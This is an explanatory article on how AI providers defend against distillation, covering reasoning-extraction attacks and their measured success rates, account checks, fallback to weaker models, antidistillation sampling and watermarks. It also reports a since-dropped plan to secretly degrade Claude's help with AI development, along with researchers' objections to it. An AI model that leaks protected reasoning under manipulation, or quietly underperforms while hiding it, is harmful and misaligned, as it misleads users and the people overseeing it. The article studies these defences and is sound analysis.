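In a long conversation, the model needs access to its earlier reasoning. Anthropic therefore sends the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, which only Anthropic's systems can read, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request. In the summer campaigns, copiers manipulated the models into writing this reasoning out.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that now stops many of these attempts. When a block of Claude's reasoning is sent back, the system verifies that the developer's standing instructions, the available tools and the earlier messages have not changed since Claude produced it. If any have changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI does something similar for its new models, discarding the later reasoning when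 someone changes an earlier message, and that it prevents older models with weaker protections from reading the new models' reasoning.

On some models, Anthropic also limits the use of reasoning to the account that created it and others in the same organization. If any other account sends the reasoning, the system drops it and continues without it. This makes stolen or purchased transcripts less useful and a banned copier's work harder to continue from a new account.

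Coverage is incomplete. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the conversation check applies to every account that connects its own software to the model. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because most of the abuse came from them. This also gave established customers longer to adapt. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI still had to extend its protections to copies of its models that partner companies host.

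This protection creates extra work for developers whose software uses the model. The check can break software that summarizes the older parts of a long conversation, inserts reminders, or changes the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers versions of two of these functions, both still in testing. Developers can also let the system drop the affected reasoning, but the model then has to continue without it, which can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes and the customer pays for.

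When a conversation stays unchanged, Anthropic can reuse earlier computation, which makes requests cheaper and faster and partly makes up for the extra work. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as its programming tool Claude Code, don't need to change anything, so that work falls on outside developers, some of whom sell products that compete with Claude Code.

### Measured effects

OpenAI tested its defences against automated attackers that adapted to what happened. It pooled the results of six attacker models, which could see only what an outside user could. One set of attacks targeted reasoning from an earlier request, and the other targeted reasoning from the current one.

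| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction | Expected successes in a million attempts, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold | 2,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25-fold | 9,000 |

These are large improvements. Reasoning about the current request is probably still harder to protect because the model uses it while writing the answer, so OpenAI can't remove it. OpenAI has to rely on training the model to refuse and on filters that catch leaks in the output. The last column shows the yield if an attacker could make a million attempts without losing its accounts, which is unlikely, so the real yield should be lower.

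The comparison changed the model and the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards would help separate their effects, and OpenAI is already adding some of those safeguards to that model, according to OKDiario. OpenAI also used its own attackers, and a laboratory with months to work and a lot to gain might find something they missed.

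Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" from real traffic that the company's new methods reduced the data copiers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the reasoning tokens that copiers extract.

A campaign that used to collect a million records of reasoning would now collect 100,000 at one end of the range and 10,000 at the other. Even the smaller number is about the size of the Shanghai researchers' training set. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the measured total would fall if a copier switched to an undiscovered method.

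KultureGeek notes that no independent auditor has checked the October figure, and that it covers only Anthropic's platform. Anthropic's September report counted exchanges of all kinds, but the October figure covers only reasoning, so it doesn't show whether copiers are collecting fewer programs and ordinary answers. According to The Tribune, Anthropic gave up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic by turning copiers away.

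### Answers from a weaker model

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a fallback between answering and refusing. If a filter flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and Anthropic told the user. A customer whose request is flagged by mistake therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. A copier whose request is flagged can't collect Fable 5's answer but still gets a useful one from Opus 4.8, whose reasoning Zhipu was recording that same month.

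The system card, a technical document published with the model, described another restriction that the launch announcement left out. Anthropic would make Claude less effective at developing leading language models, including building the systems that train them, without telling the user. This restriction was aimed at competitors whether or not they were distilling Claude.

Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. The system card argued that such terms restrain only companies willing to obey them, and that Claude had become good enough to speed up rivals who might not have comparable safeguards. Secrecy also has a practical advantage, because someone probing a filter can learn from visible blocks which attempts failed and improve the next one.

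AI researchers objected strongly. A user who receives a poor answer cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or the company degraded the answer. Users who don't know that a filter has misjudged them can't report it, so the company doesn't receive the complaints that would help it improve the filter. The restriction also affected AI safety researchers, because much of their work involves training and modifying language models. Several could not tell whether it covered their projects.

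By 11 June, Anthropic had abandoned the secrecy. It now openly sends requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The change has led to many more false alarms, which Anthropic hopes to reduce. One user was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The user thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without being told.

Secretly degrading answers might have worked better against individual researchers than against the companies that worried Anthropic. The American agencies' September advisory says that copiers' software checks the quality of answers to detect such degradation. This check would be harder with a new model whose normal performance the copier had never seen, but the copier could compare answers across accounts or types of request.

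### Where copiers go instead

Copiers can switch to another model when one is well defended, as Zhipu did when it left Fable for models with weaker safeguards. Fable's own safeguards worked, but Zhipu still collected solutions to its security puzzles from the other models.

The platform for life scientists did the same thing automatically. It used more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse. Before releasing an update, the developer tested the system with such requests, and the test failed if any reached Claude.

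One company's safeguards do less to prevent copying if a similar model elsewhere lacks them. They still help if they push a copier towards an older, weaker model, since weaker teacher models produced less capable student models in experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues. That benefit disappears if a competitor's model is just as strong and easier to copy.

### Answers that teach a student less

Researchers have also tried to change the teacher's text so that it is still useful to a reader but worse for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this while the teacher chooses each token. The choice depends on how likely the teacher considers a token and on how much damage the token would do to a student:

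$$p(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v) + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $\tau$ controls how random the teacher's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The provider does not know the copier's student, so it estimates the damage $\Delta$ with a stand-in model:

$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v)$$

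The first gradient is the direction that makes the stand-in worse at a chosen task, as measured by its loss $\ell$. The second is the direction training on the token would push the stand-in. When the two point the same way, training on that token makes the student worse at the task. If two tokens are almost equally good continuations, the teacher can output the more damaging one with little harm to its own answer.

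The researchers tested this on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. They compared it with ordinary random sampling, adjusted to make the teacher equally accurate under both methods. Students learned substantially less from the altered reasoning. According to a recorded talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, when the teacher solved 80 percent of the problems, its students' accuracy fell from 62 percent to about 45 percent.

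The student models still solved almost half the problems, and the teacher model's text got worse. Most of it looked reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in problems about schoolchildren's money, which a paying customer would notice. The speaker also expected that someone copying the model could filter out the altered text. Later research has tried to keep the altered reasoning coherent.

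A provider that already hides its model's reasoning has less need of this method, because the provider would have to alter the answers that customers pay for. Reinforcement learning might also repair the handicap, as it made up for missing reasoning in the study by Javaheri and colleagues.

A different approach leaves the answer's quality almost unchanged and adds a hidden statistical mark. The provider could use a secret key to select half the vocabulary at each step and slightly favour words from that half. Unmarked text would use the favoured words about 50 percent of the time. If a student trained on marked answers used them 51 percent of the time in a sample of 40,000 tokens, the difference would be

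$$\frac{0.51 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25 / 40{,}000}} = \frac{0.01}{0.0025} = 4$$

standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce if the choices were independent.

A mark of this kind cannot prevent copying, but it could be better evidence of copying than the resemblance between Kimi K3's reasoning and Claude's. It would not identify who collected the answers, since the copy's developer might have bought them or found them on the public internet. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has cited such a mark as evidence in the cases described here.

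### Purchased logs and ordinary answers

Most of these defences depend on something unusual about the request or the account. Conversations that a company buys, as SenseTime did, may contain nothing unusual, because they record Claude answering real programmers' questions. The provider can ban the reseller that recorded the conversations, but it cannot recall the copies already sold. Summaries and account checks make these logs less valuable by keeping the exact reasoning out of them, but the logs still contain the finished programs and the record of how Claude used its tools.

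Harmless answers present the same difficulty on a larger scale, because any answer good enough to sell can also be used to train a copy. In experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues, even very strict filters left enough harmless material for a student model to learn from. A provider could withhold ordinary programming answers only by withholding the product. The American export controls on Fable and Mythos, which the government has since lifted, came close to doing that. Uren thinks they probably prevented Chinese distillation of those models, because they stopped practically everyone from using them.

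### Shared warnings and government action

Providers can make it harder for copiers to move between models by warning each other. OpenAI gives other companies technical details that help them recognize the same operators, according to Asianet Newsable. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also shared its findings about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, and worked with outside providers to shut down accounts that reached its models through their services. Companies have to exchange warnings quickly because they become less useful as the operators change addresses and accounts.

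The White House memorandum of April 2026 promised help with this. As Uren summarizes it, the government would share information, support the development of best practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He was unimpressed, particularly by the promise to explore measures rather than take them. The memorandum evidently did not stop Alibaba. By Anthropic's dates, the campaign described in its June letter began one day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

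According to Uren, Reuters reported in mid-June that the government had held off on a stronger measure to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. It had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist kept by the Commerce Department.

Providers also face obstacles to legal action. Suing for breach of contract, the violation that Toner described to the Senate, is most useful against a known customer within reach of a court. In these cases, the customer on record is often an invented person or someone whose key was stolen, and the company that benefits is in China.

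### Whether to restrict distillation

The companies argue for restriction mainly on the grounds that capable copies without safeguards are dangerous. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, agrees that policymakers are right to take the threat seriously. Restriction also has an economic rationale, since developers have less reason to pay for research if rivals can cheaply obtain the abilities it produces.

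One argument against broad restrictions on distillation, which means training on another model's answers, is that the method is common. Interconnects points out that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Elon Musk's company xAI has distilled OpenAI's models, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about this in court, Musk began his answer with "Generally AI companies distill". A rule against the method would affect American companies and academic laboratories as well as the Chinese companies it was meant for. The Frontier Model Forum says it doesn't want to discourage authorized distillation, and OpenAI sells distillation as a service.

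The charge of a double standard may be one reason why the developers' more recent statements emphasize safety. *Distilling the arguments down* recounts that when the dispute over DeepSeek began in early 2025, critics compared the developers' complaint with that of authors and publishers, and the backlash was so strong that the developers hastily stopped complaining in public.

A narrower rule could target the fraudulent accounts, stolen keys and secret forwarding of customers' data without restricting the training method. Few people defend those practices, and the rule would not affect a university that trains a small model on openly obtained answers. But enforcing it would still mean acting against a market that Uren considers too profitable and adaptable to dismantle. The market's many other customers would sustain it even if every AI laboratory stopped buying. Uren expects the sellers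 to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban on access.

Uren thinks penalties against particular companies would deter copying better than attempts to close the market. Anthropic made a similar suggestion in its June letter, noting that Alibaba is listed in New York and answers to American investors and regulators. But Uren doubts the Trump administration would risk its relations with China to impose such penalties.
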